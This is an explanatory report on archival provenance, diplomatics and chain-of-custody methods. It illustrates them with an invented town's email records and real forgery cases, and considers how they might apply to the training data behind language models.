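# Archival Provenance and Authenticity Methods Applied to What AI Models Know

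## Where a model's knowledge comes from and what provenance means

Provenance means where something came from and what has happened to it since. Archivists, who look after the documents that governments, companies and families leave behind, have worked with the idea since the nineteenth century, because knowing where a document came from and who has held it helps them decide whether it is what it is claimed to be. They call these documents records. A record is something that a person or organization made or received in the course of some activity and kept as evidence of that activity. It is authentic if it is what it is claimed to be and nobody has altered or corrupted it. An authentic record can still contain false information, such as a tax return on which the taxpayer lied.

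Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Much of it comes from the web, and most of it reaches the model without a record of its provenance. Whether archival methods could make a model's answers more trustworthy depends first on how the model learns facts.

### How a model acquires facts

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random starting values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program averages these penalties over a batch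 of text, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch. Facts enter the weights only through these adjustments. Training on the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima" makes "Lima" slightly more probable after those words, and after enough such sentences the model can name Peru's capital without consulting a document. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state in this way.

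A model gains factual knowledge gradually during pretraining and loses some of it along the way. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a fact's probability as rising step by step, with forgetting that follows a power law in the number of training steps. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what a model knows to its pretraining text, tested a model of about a billion weights every 20,000 steps. The model learned some facts and lost others throughout training, and it recalled frequent facts better than rare ones.

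Observations of this kind leave some doubt about how often a fact appeared in a model's training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by inventing 2,048 facts, about things such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserting paraphrases of them into the pretraining text of new models. On multiple-choice questions about facts that had been left out, the models scored at about chance. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions. The same experiments show how closely stored knowledge is tied to the wording that produced it. In a small English–Arabic model, training on a fact in one language counted for less than 1 percent as much, when answering in the other, as training on it in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9 percent.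 Commercial models are far larger, so these figures may not apply to them.

The penalty doesn't depend on who wrote a text or how they knew what they wrote. A rumour repeated on a thousand websites can therefore influence the model more than a court record on a single page, unless developers filter or weight the text before training.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected body of text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also add facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, including a cure for a nonexistent disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned new facts, and they could generally recognise a right answer before they could produce it. Varied wording helps. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its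 Weights?* (2026), models that had seen one statement repeatedly often gave only roughly right answers when a question required them to apply the fact, and varied examples raised their strict accuracy.

### What a web page loses on the way

Take an invented page. On 3 May 2023 the water department of a small town, Aldham, posts a notice on its website. The page has an address that belongs to the town, a date, and the name of the engineer in charge. It links to the laboratory report behind the decision and to the notice of 28 April that it replaces. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the page's code along with its address and the time of the visit. An extraction program picks out the main text and discards menus, links and layout. The training program then cuts the text into tokens and packs it in with unrelated documents. The model receives this:

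> Tap water in Aldham is safe to drink again. Residents no longer need to boil it.

The address is gone, and it was the best sign that a public body issued the notice. The date and the engineer's name survive only if they were in the main text and the extraction program kept that line. The links to the laboratory report and the April notice are also gone. The April notice may well be elsewhere in the training text, also undated, with its instruction for the same residents to boil their water.

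Training-data pipelines discard different information, mostly for reasons that have little to do with provenance. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of formatting in training text, reports that the developers of FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, ran their extraction tool in its default plain-text mode. The developers of DCLM, another collection, chose a different tool because it was eight times faster at the same benchmark quality. Meta's Llama 3 team removed formatting markers because they judged them harmful to a model that learns mainly from web text. Newer collections, which draw on PDF files, keep more of the structure. This helps somewhat, but headings show how a document was laid out and seldom identify who issued it.

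The web address is the easiest lost detail to restore, because developers often still have it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out that many collections derive from Common Crawl, an open store of crawled pages, and come with addresses. Standard training documents leave them out. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of training with such information, notes that an address can reveal a country, a region and a news outlet, all of which are lost in plain text. It also suggests that a publication date could help a model with a question like "Who is the president?", whose answer depends on the year.

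An experiment by Davidson and colleagues suggests what can happen without dates. They trained models on an invented fact, then rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and trained the models further. The models switched to the new answer when they had to produce one, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still confirmed it, as they did the new one. The training sentences had never stated that the old answer no longer held. A model trained on both Aldham notices could likewise agree with whichever one the user mentioned.

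Retrieval avoids part of the problem. When a user asks a question, a search program fetches documents that seem relevant and places them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. A fetched document can include its address and date. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which examines how models handle good and bad sources, supplied a web address with every document. So a system that retrieves the Aldham notice could show the model which office issued it and when, even if pretraining had lost both.

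### Two senses of provenance

In computing, provenance usually means the lineage of a single item. The dictionary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes a World Wide Web Consortium definition of provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". For the Aldham notice, that would cover the web address, the crawl date, the extraction tool and the collection the text ended up in. With a complete lineage, an engineer could trace a line of training text back to its source page.

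The same dictionary's archival definition instead describes the relationships between records and the people or organisations that created, gathered, kept and used them in the course of their activities. Archivists therefore keep the records of one administrative unit apart from those of any other. The Society of American Archivists traces this practice to the French principle of *respect des fonds* (a *fonds* is the whole body of records from one creator) and to Prussian archivists who made it stricter. The rule exists because each record helps readers understand the others. An archive would keep the Aldham notice in the water department's files, with the laboratory report and the April warning. A reader could then see that the department had a duty to test the water, that one bad sample led to the warning, and that a later sample ended it.

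The two senses overlap. The Consortium's definition includes people, and archivists also track the ownership and custody of single items. The main difference is whether provenance describes one thing or a body of related things. AI researchers have mostly studied the provenance of single items, and archival scholars have criticised them for it. Universal standards of data provenance, such as those Longpre (2024) calls for, would not by themselves change this. Developers could attach a correct address to every document in a training collection and still scatter the water department's records among billions of unrelated pages.

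### From archives to training data

Jo and Gebru (2019) developed the comparison between archives and machine-learning data in *Lessons from Archives*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2020. Machine-learning researchers often gathered whatever the web made available, an approach Jo and Gebru called laissez-faire. By contrast, an archive that selects its holdings follows a mission statement and a written collecting policy, and keeps a record of its decisions. At the Hoover Archives in California, for example, staff ask how rare a collection is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it may have for later generations.

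Jo and Gebru applied the idea to WebText, the training text of OpenAI's model GPT-2. OpenAI had collected about 8 million documents by following links in posts with at least three net upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, leaving out Wikipedia. Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban, so their interests shaped the collection. OpenAI had not stated when it collected the pages or how it chose among Reddit's forums, apart from blocking offensive ones. Jo and Gebru proposed a mission statement setting out WebText's scope and purpose, a companion collection of American English from groups who write little online, full-time staff under a code of ethics, and a log of what went in and what came out.

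Jo and Gebru acknowledged several obstacles. Machine-learning collections are much larger than most archives, careful documentation costs money, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Selection also gives power to whoever selects. A more important limit for this report is that Jo and Gebru cared chiefly about bias, consent and representation, and treated provenance as one of several checks when an archive chooses material. They did not ask whether a model with information about the origin of its text would answer more accurately.

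Some archival ideas were already present in AI. Gebru had led the 2018 proposal *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire for dataset makers. The information scholar Frances Corry argues that archival theory helped shape such documents, according to Pejathaya (2026) in *New Open-Access Article*, a University of Pittsburgh notice. *Archives and AI*, by Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021), interprets Jo and Gebru's paper as a call for archivists to apply their recordkeeping skills to the data behind AI. In the journal special issue *AI and Archives*, the editors cautiously describe an "archival turn" in AI research.

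### Three questions for the evidence

A model's answers can benefit from any of this only if someone can record a text's origin faithfully, the model can use that record well, and a reader can check an answer against that record.

Two cryptographic tools help with faithful recording. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces, for all practical purposes, a different string. Anyone who kept the original hash can recompute it later and compare the two to see whether the file has changed. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the code, and a valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file.

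Neither tool tests whether the content is true. If the Aldham laboratory mixed up its samples, the department could sign a false notice and the signature would still be valid. Also, a hash of the original web page no longer matches once an extraction program has removed the menus and links, so the proof does not cover the text in a training collection unless someone also documents the extraction.

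An accurate provenance record helps little if a model doesn't use it. All the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested in 2025 could identify the better sources when asked, but they did not consistently act on that judgement. This problem may be worse in pretraining, where a label can affect an answer only by changing the weights.

An answer is easiest to check when the system retrieves documents. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, Finn and Khosrowi describe an assistant for eLuxemburgensia, a digital collection of historical sources from Luxembourg. The assistant answers questions with a short text and references to the sources it used, so a reader can open those sources and see whether they support the answer. A model that answers from stored knowledge has no retrieved sources to check. It can produce a reference if a user asks, but it does so the same way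 it produces the answer, by predicting likely text, so the work it names may not support the claim or may not exist.

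## How archivists judge whether a record can be trusted

In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if a temple, treasury, public office or archive had kept it. People eventually abused this by depositing forgeries. Luciana Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989) traces the first countermeasures to the emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code, which included practical rules for recognising forgeries. These rules, and later papal ones, covered only the outward form of documents that imperial and papal offices were issuing at the time. They did not help with charters several centuries old, which rulers and churches often presented to support a claim.

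In the fifteenth century, the Renaissance scholar Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed gift from the emperor to the pope, was a forgery. In 1675 Daniel Van Papenbroeck, one of a group of scholars separating fact from legend in the lives of the saints, published principles for judging old parchments. He applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it forged. This cast doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with a general method for judging documents, set out in the six-part treatise *De Re Diplomatica*. He had sorted about two hundred documents into groups and compared their material, ink, script, language, punctuation, abbreviations, set phrases, signatures and seals.

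Mabillon's book founded diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being, what form they take and how they reach later readers. (The name comes from *diploma*, a folded document.) An office that issues many documents develops habits, and a charter said to come from that office should show them. If the charter's script came into use a century after the date it bears, the charter is at best a later copy. But a mismatch doesn't always point to forgery. In the nineteenth century Julius Ficker noticed charters whose dates did not fit their places of issue, and he distinguished between when a legal act took place and when someone documented it.

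European archivists learned diplomatics as part of their training, while North American archivists relied mainly on history. Duranti argued that its principles hold for documents of any period and that archivists should adapt them to modern office records. Cunha (2024) writes in *Discrimen veri ac falsi* that the aim is still to verify that sources are authentic, as it was in Mabillon's day, though scholars now apply the method to new periods and regions.

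### Archival reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Diplomatics covers the form of a record but not the truth of its content, so archivists need separate terms for the different ways a record can be trustworthy.

In archival terms, a record is reliable to the extent that it can stand for the facts it reports. For example, an official can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as if it were the fact that its holder is a citizen. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti derives reliability only from a complete form and a controlled procedure. A complete form usually includes at least a date, which ties the maker to the information, and a signature, which makes someone answerable for it. A controlled procedure has rules about who may sign, who else must report the same fact, and where the record goes for checking and filing.

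Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one on paper, and the records office routes it. The manager emails the other directly to the employee, without copying the records office or requesting an acknowledgement. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the signed memo and should check the emailed one. An electronic seal on the email wouldn't change this. An archive can't make up for careless recordkeeping afterwards either. Under a 2008 policy framework in the InterPARES Trust dictionary, archival reliability is the "sole responsibility" of whoever makes the record.

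A record is accurate if its content is correct. Duranti's 2007 slides, *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, base accuracy on the competence of the record's author and on controls over how people record and transmit the content. But *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022), which Duranti co-wrote, calls a record accurate if its data are "unchanged and unchangeable", which is closer to what other archivists mean by integrity.

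A record's authenticity consists of its identity and its integrity. Heather MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* defines identity as the attributes that distinguish a record from every other record, such as its author, its date and the matter it concerns. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects, and which respects are essential depends on the record's purpose. A plain-text copy of an email can be authentic if it shows the author, recipients, date and content, but a copy of a map must also keep the colours. By this standard, the Aldham notice in a training collection has lost its identity, though its missing layout hardly matters.

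These qualities can come apart in almost any combination:

- Like a tax return on which the taxpayer lied, a birth certificate on which a clerk has accidentally entered the wrong date is authentic and inaccurate. The certificate is one of Duranti's examples from 1989.
- Medieval landowners who lost their charters to fire or war sometimes made new ones with the same information and counterfeit seals. Duranti classes these as forgeries whose content was true.
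- A sealed email from an office with no rules for making records is authentic but has little archival reliability.
- An unsigned, undated memo may have survived without a single change, so its integrity is perfect and its identity unknown.

Archivists draw one inference from a record's form to the truth of its content. Duranti writes that readers can presume the content is true if the record was reliable when made and has stayed authentic since. The law has a similar rule for business records, and MacNeil and Mak (2007) set out its three grounds in *Constructions of Authenticity*. People who regularly make such records develop accurate habits, colleagues who rely on the records notice errors, and employees who falsify them risk dismissal. All three grounds are weak when the organisation itself wants a false entry. Common-law courts therefore also require that neither the person who observed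 the event nor the person who recorded it had a motive to misrepresent it.

### Why digital records survive only as copies

An email is readable only while software is displaying it, unlike a paper letter, which stays readable in a drawer. When the reader closes the email, only stored data remains, and software has to turn that data into a message again for the next reader. The InterPARES researchers, who began work in 1999, therefore concluded that "it is only possible to preserve the ability to reproduce the record". Even when the data is intact, a program can display it wrongly, and each move to a new disk, file format or mail system adds another chance of error.

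For paper records, archivists had treated continuous custody as enough to call a record authentic. InterPARES extended the idea to every process that stores, converts and displays a digital record. Canadian law changed in a similar way. Courts had preferred original documents because alterations are easier to detect on them. Amendments passed in 2000 let a party prove the integrity of the computer system that stored an electronic document instead of producing an original.

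InterPARES had hoped to rely more on the document itself. Its Authenticity Task Force, which MacNeil chaired, began with a template, in the tradition of Mabillon, that listed every known element of form in an ideal electronic record. The researchers then compared the template with working computer systems. Many of the first systems they studied did not appear to contain records at all, because their contents kept changing. In the others, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a given element mattered to authenticity. They had to give up their plan for a catalogue of record types, each with its own requirements.

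The organisations themselves relied mostly on context: passwords and user profiles, rules against changing finished records, logs of users' actions, and backups. MacNeil thought their confidence was often misplaced, because some of them had so few controls. The template had also treated context too broadly for the researchers to examine these controls closely, so they could not establish, for example, which actions a typical log recorded.

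The Task Force drew up its requirements by comparing these practices with the recommendations of an earlier University of British Columbia project, and revised them after comments from other archivists. The requirements therefore reflect expert judgement about good practice. MacNeil left it to practitioners and scholars to test them, and the article reports no trial on deliberately falsified records. The fifth phase of InterPARES, on artificial intelligence, runs from 2021 to 2026 (Duranti, 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*).

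### The requirements, applied to an email

The Task Force wrote its requirements for the preserver, usually an archive, which must judge records that someone else created. Eight "benchmark" requirements concern the creator's recordkeeping. From how the creator made and kept the records, the archive can infer that they are authentic, which is called a presumption of authenticity. The presumption is stronger when the creator met more of the requirements and met them more fully.

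In 2026, a council inquiry in Aldham, the invented town from earlier, is investigating who decided to lift the boil-water notice three years before, and on what grounds. The town has transferred its old emails to an archive. They include a message dated 3 May 2023 from Ellen Marsh, the engineer in charge, to the town's web editor: "Tuesday's sample is clean. Please lift the boil notice today."

| Requirement | Question about the email | What a good answer supports |
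|---|---|---|
| A.1 Record attributes and their link to the record | Do the basic facts about its origin and handling stay attached to it? | Its identity, and a starting point for judging integrity |
| A.2 Access privileges | Who could create, change, annotate, move or destroy it, and did the town enforce those limits? | Few people could have altered it |
| A.3 Protection against loss and corruption | Could staff prevent, discover and correct damage? | Damage would probably not have gone unnoticed |
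| A.4 Protection against media decay and technological change | Did the town safeguard records when it replaced disks or software? | The message came through those changes intact |
| A.5 Documentary forms | Had the town laid down what a record of such a decision must contain? | The archive can judge whether the email is complete |
| A.6 Authentication | If the law or the town's needs called for a formal declaration of authenticity, who had to make it, and how? | A responsible person vouched for the email at a known time |
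| A.7 Authoritative record | If there are several copies, which is the official one? | The archive is examining the right copy |
| A.8 Transfer of documentation | Had the town decided which documentation must accompany records that left its live system? | The archive can place the email in its context |

Requirement A.1 has the most parts. For identity, it covers the names of the author, writer, originator and addressee, the action or matter, the dates the record was written, sent, received and filed, its link to other records of the same activity, and any attachments. The author, writer and originator can be different people. If Marsh told an assistant to send the message from the assistant's own account, Marsh is the author, and the assistant is both the writer and the originator, the person who owns the email address. For integrity, A.1 covers the office that handled the matter, the office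 responsible for keeping the official record, the kinds of annotation added later, and any technical changes.

Suppose the archive finds that the mail system recorded the names, subject, and times of sending and receipt. Nobody gave the email a file code, so nothing connects it with the papers on the April contamination. The InterPARES researchers often found this gap in real systems. The message lists a laboratory report as an attachment, but the report is missing from the transfer. Aldham made good nightly backups, but three technicians could edit any mailbox, and the log of their actions begins only in 2024, the year the town also changed mail systems without documenting the move. The town had no set form for lifting a boil notice and no rule requiring authentication. It had not said whether Marsh's copy or the editor's was official, and it sent the archive no documentation of the old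 system.

This is a weak basis for presuming the email authentic. The Task Force set no pass mark, so an archivist has to decide whether the evidence is enough, and a careful one would decide it isn't. The gaps don't show that the email is a forgery, because most of them come from ordinary carelessness and would look the same whether or not someone had tampered with the message.

### When the presumption is too weak

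The archivist then has to verify the email by examining the message itself and gathering information about it from other sources. The Task Force suggested six methods, without ruling out others: comparing the email with copies elsewhere or on backup tapes, checking it against a register of incoming and outgoing records, analyzing the text, forensically analyzing the medium or script, studying system logs, and obtaining testimony from a trusted third party.

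To check the Aldham email, the archivist can start with the backup from the night of 3 May 2023. If its text matches the archive's copy, nobody altered the message between that night and the transfer, unless they also altered the backup. The web editor's copy is a second one to compare. The mail server's list of outgoing messages serves as a register, and an entry with the right time and addresses supports the email's identity. The archivist can also compare the text with Marsh's other emails. A mention of something Marsh could not have known on 3 May would be strong evidence against the email's authenticity.

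The laboratory, an outside party, can supply its own copy of the missing report, which would restore the attachment that the Task Force considered an integral part of the record. Forensic analysis of the old server's disk might reveal later editing, if the town still has the disk. The technicians' log does not help for 2023.

If every available check agrees, the archivist can conclude that the message very probably left Marsh's account on 3 May and that nobody has changed it since. The Task Force aimed for this kind of circumstantial probability and did not promise certainty. The checks can't rule out that a colleague used Marsh's password, though the web editor might remember talking to Marsh that day.

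The inquiry will receive a copy, and a second set of requirements applies to the archive that produces it. The Task Force called these "baseline" requirements because an archive must meet all three before it can attest that its copies are authentic:

- **B.1, controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction.** The archive must keep unbroken custody, carry out and monitor security procedures, and ensure that copying leaves the content unchanged, along with any required annotations and elements of form.
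- **B.2, documentation of reproduction and its effects.** The archive must record when it made the copy, who was responsible, how the copy relates to what the town transferred, and how copying affected form, content, accessibility and use. If the copy is known to be imperfect, users must be able to find that out easily.
- **B.3, archival description.** The catalogue entry for the whole body of records must explain its legal, organisational, procedural and documentary context and describe the changes that the records have undergone since their creation.

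If the archive converts the email to PDF, for instance, B.2 requires it to record the conversion and any loss of formatting. Once the archive attests to the copy, others treat it as faithful unless someone proves otherwise. An archivist copying a paper record only had to certify that the copy matched the original in front of them. But the original email disappeared when Marsh closed it, so the archive's certificate now depends on its documentation of every step since.

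The inquiry can now use the email as evidence that Marsh told the web editor to lift the notice. Whether Marsh had the authority to decide this is a question of archival reliability, and the email's reliability is weak because it followed no set form, no second official approved it, and the records office never saw it. The inquiry should look for the town's rules on water safety before it treats the email as the decision itself. If those rules required the health officer's consent, the email may have been only one step in the decision, or a breach of procedure.

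Whether the sample was clean is a question of accuracy. The inquiry can use the laboratory's report to confirm that Marsh described the result correctly, but that wouldn't show the water was safe if the laboratory had tested the wrong bottle. To check for that mistake, the inquiry would need the laboratory's records of where each bottle came from, and would have to judge the authenticity and archival reliability of those records too.

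### Is authenticity a social judgement?

Some archivists doubt that tests like these measure a property of the record. MacNeil raised this objection while chairing the Task Force, in a 2001 conference paper titled *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World*. The paper traces the standards to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence, especially John Locke's view that people should judge testimony by probability, weighing the number, honesty and skill of the witnesses. Law and history adopted these ideas, and archivists inherited them. The standards also suit bureaucracies, which use records to control their staff. On this reading, a signature is partly a way to stop people asking whether a record is true. MacNeil concludes that archival reliability and authenticity are products of a particular history, and that other ways of relating records to the world are possible.

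Art restoration gives some support to the argument that authenticity depends on purpose. MacNeil and Mak describe the cleaning of Michelangelo's frescoes in the Sistine Chapel, which ended in 1994. The restorers removed dark layers from the ceiling to recover the colours they believed he had intended. Critics replied that he had added some of those layers himself to mute the colours. On the *Last Judgment*, the restorers kept the loincloths that the Church had ordered in the sixteenth century because they were historical evidence, but removed most of those they could date to after 1750. So they valued the artist's intention in one place and the painting's later history in another. MacNeil and Mak find that authenticity also depends on purpose in literary editing and law.

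The business-records rule assumes an office with a clear hierarchy and close supervision. A community that settles its affairs by word of mouth, or a small charity whose staff decide things by telephone, will look untrustworthy by that standard even if its few documents are honest and correct. An archive that applied the InterPARES requirements mechanically would likewise favour large organisations with good paperwork.

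MacNeil wanted archivists to keep their standards. Societies want to hold officials accountable, records help them do so, and people can act on a conclusion that is well supported for now, even if it isn't certain. MacNeil and Mak likewise say that the legal assumptions about business records are partial but not therefore invalid.

In a later reply, *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions*, Pacheco, Guardado Da Silva and Vieira De Freitas (2023) accept more of the objection. They treat authenticity as a matter of degree that depends on what a user needs the record for. In their view, archivists can't declare a record authentic and can only supply as much evidence as possible and let users decide. The Task Force, by contrast, expected archives to attest to their copies. Letting users decide better suits a public with many different purposes, but it leaves more work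 to readers who may not know what a mail log can show.

The objection is strongest on which features of a record are essential and how much evidence is enough, because communities do decide these things. A court and a historian, for example, could reasonably disagree about whether the Aldham email is good enough without its original formatting. But whether someone changed the word "clean" after 3 May doesn't depend on anyone's conventions, and it can be checked against the backup.

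Relying on a document's documentation rather than the document itself creates a problem that conventions can't remove. Pacheco and colleagues point out that people create metadata, the structured information about a record, and choose what to include and leave out. At Aldham, the mail log and the backups are also files on the town's computers, and some of the people whose conduct is under inquiry control them. Before relying on these files, the inquiry has to find out who could edit them.

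## How chain of custody protects records and how it fails

The Aldham inquiry had to find out who could have edited the files it relied on. To answer that kind of question, archivists trace the chain of custody, the documented sequence of people and institutions that have held a record. If they can name every holder, and none had a reason to change the record, tampering is unlikely.

### Jenkinson's argument

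Hilary Jenkinson, who later ran Britain's Public Record Office, defined archives in his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) as documents that people drew up or used in the course of business and that they or their legitimate successors kept for their own reference. According to Tschan's *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (2002), Jenkinson inferred from this definition that archives were impartial, because nobody wrote or kept them with future historians in mind. He also considered them authentic, because the people who needed them for their work had looked after them throughout. Unbroken custody also leaves no period in which an unknown person could have altered a document or added one.

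In his 1953 lecture *Jewish History and Archives*, Jenkinson gave the example of an accountant who lists his spending to satisfy an auditor. Two centuries later, scholars use one item in the list to date a play by Shakespeare. The accountant had no reason to mislead anyone about the play, but he may well have had a reason to mislead the auditor about the money, so the list is weaker evidence of honest spending. Jenkinson's argument works best when the people who made and kept a record had no stake in the question. It gives little reason to trust the Aldham emails, because the town kept them itself for three years and some of its staff had a stake in the answer.

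Under older law, according to Duranti in *Archives as a Place* (1996), a document could serve as lasting evidence only after an authority other than its creator had recognised it and taken it into custody. The German jurist Ahasver Fritsch set out the conditions in 1664: the archive had to belong to a sovereign public authority, a public officer had to deliver the document, and the archive had to place it permanently among other authentic documents.

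When records became digital, archivists again debated who should hold them. In 1992 Charles Dollar argued that electronic records keep their integrity best in the systems that produced them, and that archivists should supervise from outside and take custody only as a last resort. This saves money, but it leaves the evidence with the people whose conduct it may later be needed to prove.

### Why the surrounding records matter

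A French government instruction of 1841 set out the rule of *respect des fonds*, which keeps each creator's records together. Archivists later added the rule of original order, which keeps records in the order their creator gave them. The reasoning, as Michetti (2017) describes it in *Provenance in the Archives*, is that an office's files reflect its activities, so their arrangement is evidence too. Duranti adds that fixing each document's place among the others makes tampering easy to identify, because a forger has to produce something that fits the documents around it.

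*Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes* (Eastwood, 2004) reports that Jenkinson also made staff keep old labels, filing strings and stitching when they rebound a volume, and write an accurate account of the work. If a string once ran through every sheet in a file, a sheet without a hole was probably added later.

Original order is sometimes less informative. In 1966 Peter Scott pointed out that records seldom have a single creator with fixed duties. Offices merge, functions move between them, and the way records are filed may have little to do with the work they document. A document in an odd place should therefore be investigated, but a reorganisation or careless filing could explain it.

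The forged Hitler diaries show how hard it is to judge a document without related records to compare it with. In 1982, journalists from the magazine *Stern* showed Josef Henke, an archivist at the West German Federal Archives, some loose sheets apparently in Hitler's handwriting. Henke recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that nothing on the sheets linked them to a government department or party agency, so he could not check them against any files. He recommended handwriting and scientific tests. The state police and two foreign experts all attributed the handwriting to Hitler.

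In April 1983 *Stern* announced sixty volumes of diaries attributed to Hitler, and Henke and a colleague finally had dated entries to check. An entry for 9 January 1934 described Hitler trying to stop President Hindenburg from sparing the man blamed for the Reichstag fire. According to Reich Chancellery records, Hindenburg had already refused mercy on 6 January. In another entry, a general congratulated Hitler, then 48, on the fiftieth anniversary of joining the army. The forger had misread a report of a telegram from Hitler to the general. Laboratory tests also found that the paper, ink and binding were too recent.

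Henke admitted that any historian of the period could have shown from their contents that the diaries were fake. The first loose sheets were harder to judge, and a web page that reaches a language model without its date or address is hard to judge in a similar way.

### Custody of a digital file, step by step

Two standards guide most digital archives. The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which space agencies began to develop in the early 1990s, is a general model of what an archive must do. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), its third and current edition, covers an archive's organisation and procedures as well as its computers. The second standard, PREMIS, lists in detail the facts an archive should record about its files. Its current version, the Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015), groups these facts under objects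 (such as files), events, agents (the people, organisations and programs that act on the objects) and rights.

Suppose that an archive applies both standards to Ellen Marsh's email, which told Aldham's web editor that the water sample was clean.

To transfer its email to the archive, the town exports the mailboxes and lists the files with a hash for each one. OAIS calls such a delivery a submission package. The archive recomputes the hashes when the package arrives, which reveals missing files and any that changed on the way. If the list travels with the files, someone who intercepts both can edit an email and substitute a new hash, so the town should sign the list or send it separately. The comparison can't reveal edits made before the town computed the hashes, so if a technician changed "not clean" to "clean" in 2024, the false version would pass the check.

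At intake, the archive stores its own hash of the email and the name of the hash algorithm in PREMIS fields meant for this purpose. From then on, it can test whether the file is still the one it received. If the town sent no hashes, the archive can't use this method to prove that the file was unchanged before intake.

Each time staff or software copy, check or convert a file, the archive records what happened, when, with what result, and who or what did it. These entries can reveal a gap, such as a move to a new server that nobody checked afterwards, but an action may go unlogged, and a dishonest administrator could write a false entry. Michetti notes that under OAIS a file's provenance information is itself a digital object, which needs its own provenance information, and so on. An archive has to stop adding layers at some point, for instance by depositing copies of its log with another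 institution.

A program recomputes the file's hash at intervals and compares it with the stored hash. If the two match in January but not in July, the file changed between those dates, and the archive can replace it with a sound copy from another site. These repeated checks catch failing disks, accidental edits and clumsy tampering. They miss tampering by an insider who can change both the file and the stored hash, unless someone else controls a second set of hashes. A file can also pass every check and still become useless because no current software opens it.

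The archive may convert the email to a new format to keep it readable. The converted file won't match the old hash, so the archive checks that hash just before converting, computes a new one afterwards, and records an event that links the two files. The hashes show that each file has stayed the same, but only the event record and a comparison of the files' contents show that one is a faithful version of the other. Comparing only the message text would catch missing words but not a lost attachment or a sending time that moved by an hour. If the archive keeps the original file, a later archivist can repeat the conversion.

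**Access copies.** The inquiry receives a PDF, which OAIS calls a dissemination package. If the archive publishes the PDF's hash, the inquiry can confirm that it has the file the archive issued. But it again needs the event record to check whether the PDF matches the stored email. The two may differ because the archive blacked out some personal details.

A web crawler collecting text for a language model can reach only the access copies an archive puts online, and text extraction usually drops any link to their custody history.

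### The forged papers at the National Archives

All these checks compare a record with its own earlier state, so they don't help when someone adds a document to an archive that has no exact list of its holdings. This happened at the UK National Archives in Kew, London, the successor to Jenkinson's Public Record Office.

Between 2000 and 2005 Martin Allen published three books about Britain and the Nazis. In the last, *Himmler's Secret War*, he claimed that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Winston Churchill's orders. The accepted account is that Himmler killed himself after his capture in 1945. Allen cited documents in the National Archives.

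The National Archives gives its own account in its catalogue, under *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*. In October 2004 a historian of the Second World War wrote to question some of the documents. Staff made a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, raised similar doubts, and the archive let the newspaper pay for a private laboratory to test five documents under supervision. The results indicated that all five were forgeries, and an official examination confirmed it. The archive and the police then investigated further, bringing the total to 29 forgeries.

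The published figures differ. The catalogue lists 14 files that contained forgeries, while press reports from 2008 give 12. One passage in the catalogue says government laboratories tested all 24 of the later finds, but a more detailed passage says staff judged six of them without tests because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of proven forgeries. If the detailed passage is right, laboratories tested 23 of the 29.

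The forgeries were poorly made. Lewis reported in *Writer based books on forged national archive files* that the forger had added letterheads with a laser printer, a device that did not exist during the war, and traced signatures in pencil before inking them. All 29 documents were typed on just four typewriters. The forgeries also contained historical mistakes, as Fenton recounted in the *Financial Times* article excerpted in History News Network's *Martin Allen*. In a letter dated October 1943, the diplomat Victor Mallet was made to call himself ambassador to Sweden, a rank he did not hold at the time. An expert at the archive also told police that the forgeries were in files that had little or no connection to their contents, the kind of mismatch that respect for original order helps to reveal.

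Allen denied involvement and said someone had set him up. He later suggested that someone had replaced the genuine documents with crude replicas after he had read them. Lewis reported that Allen was believed to be the only reader who had checked out all the affected files. After a 13-month police investigation, prosecutors decided a trial was not in the public interest, partly because of Allen's poor health, so no court has ruled on who made or planted the papers. Whoever was responsible altered the files while they were in the archive's custody.

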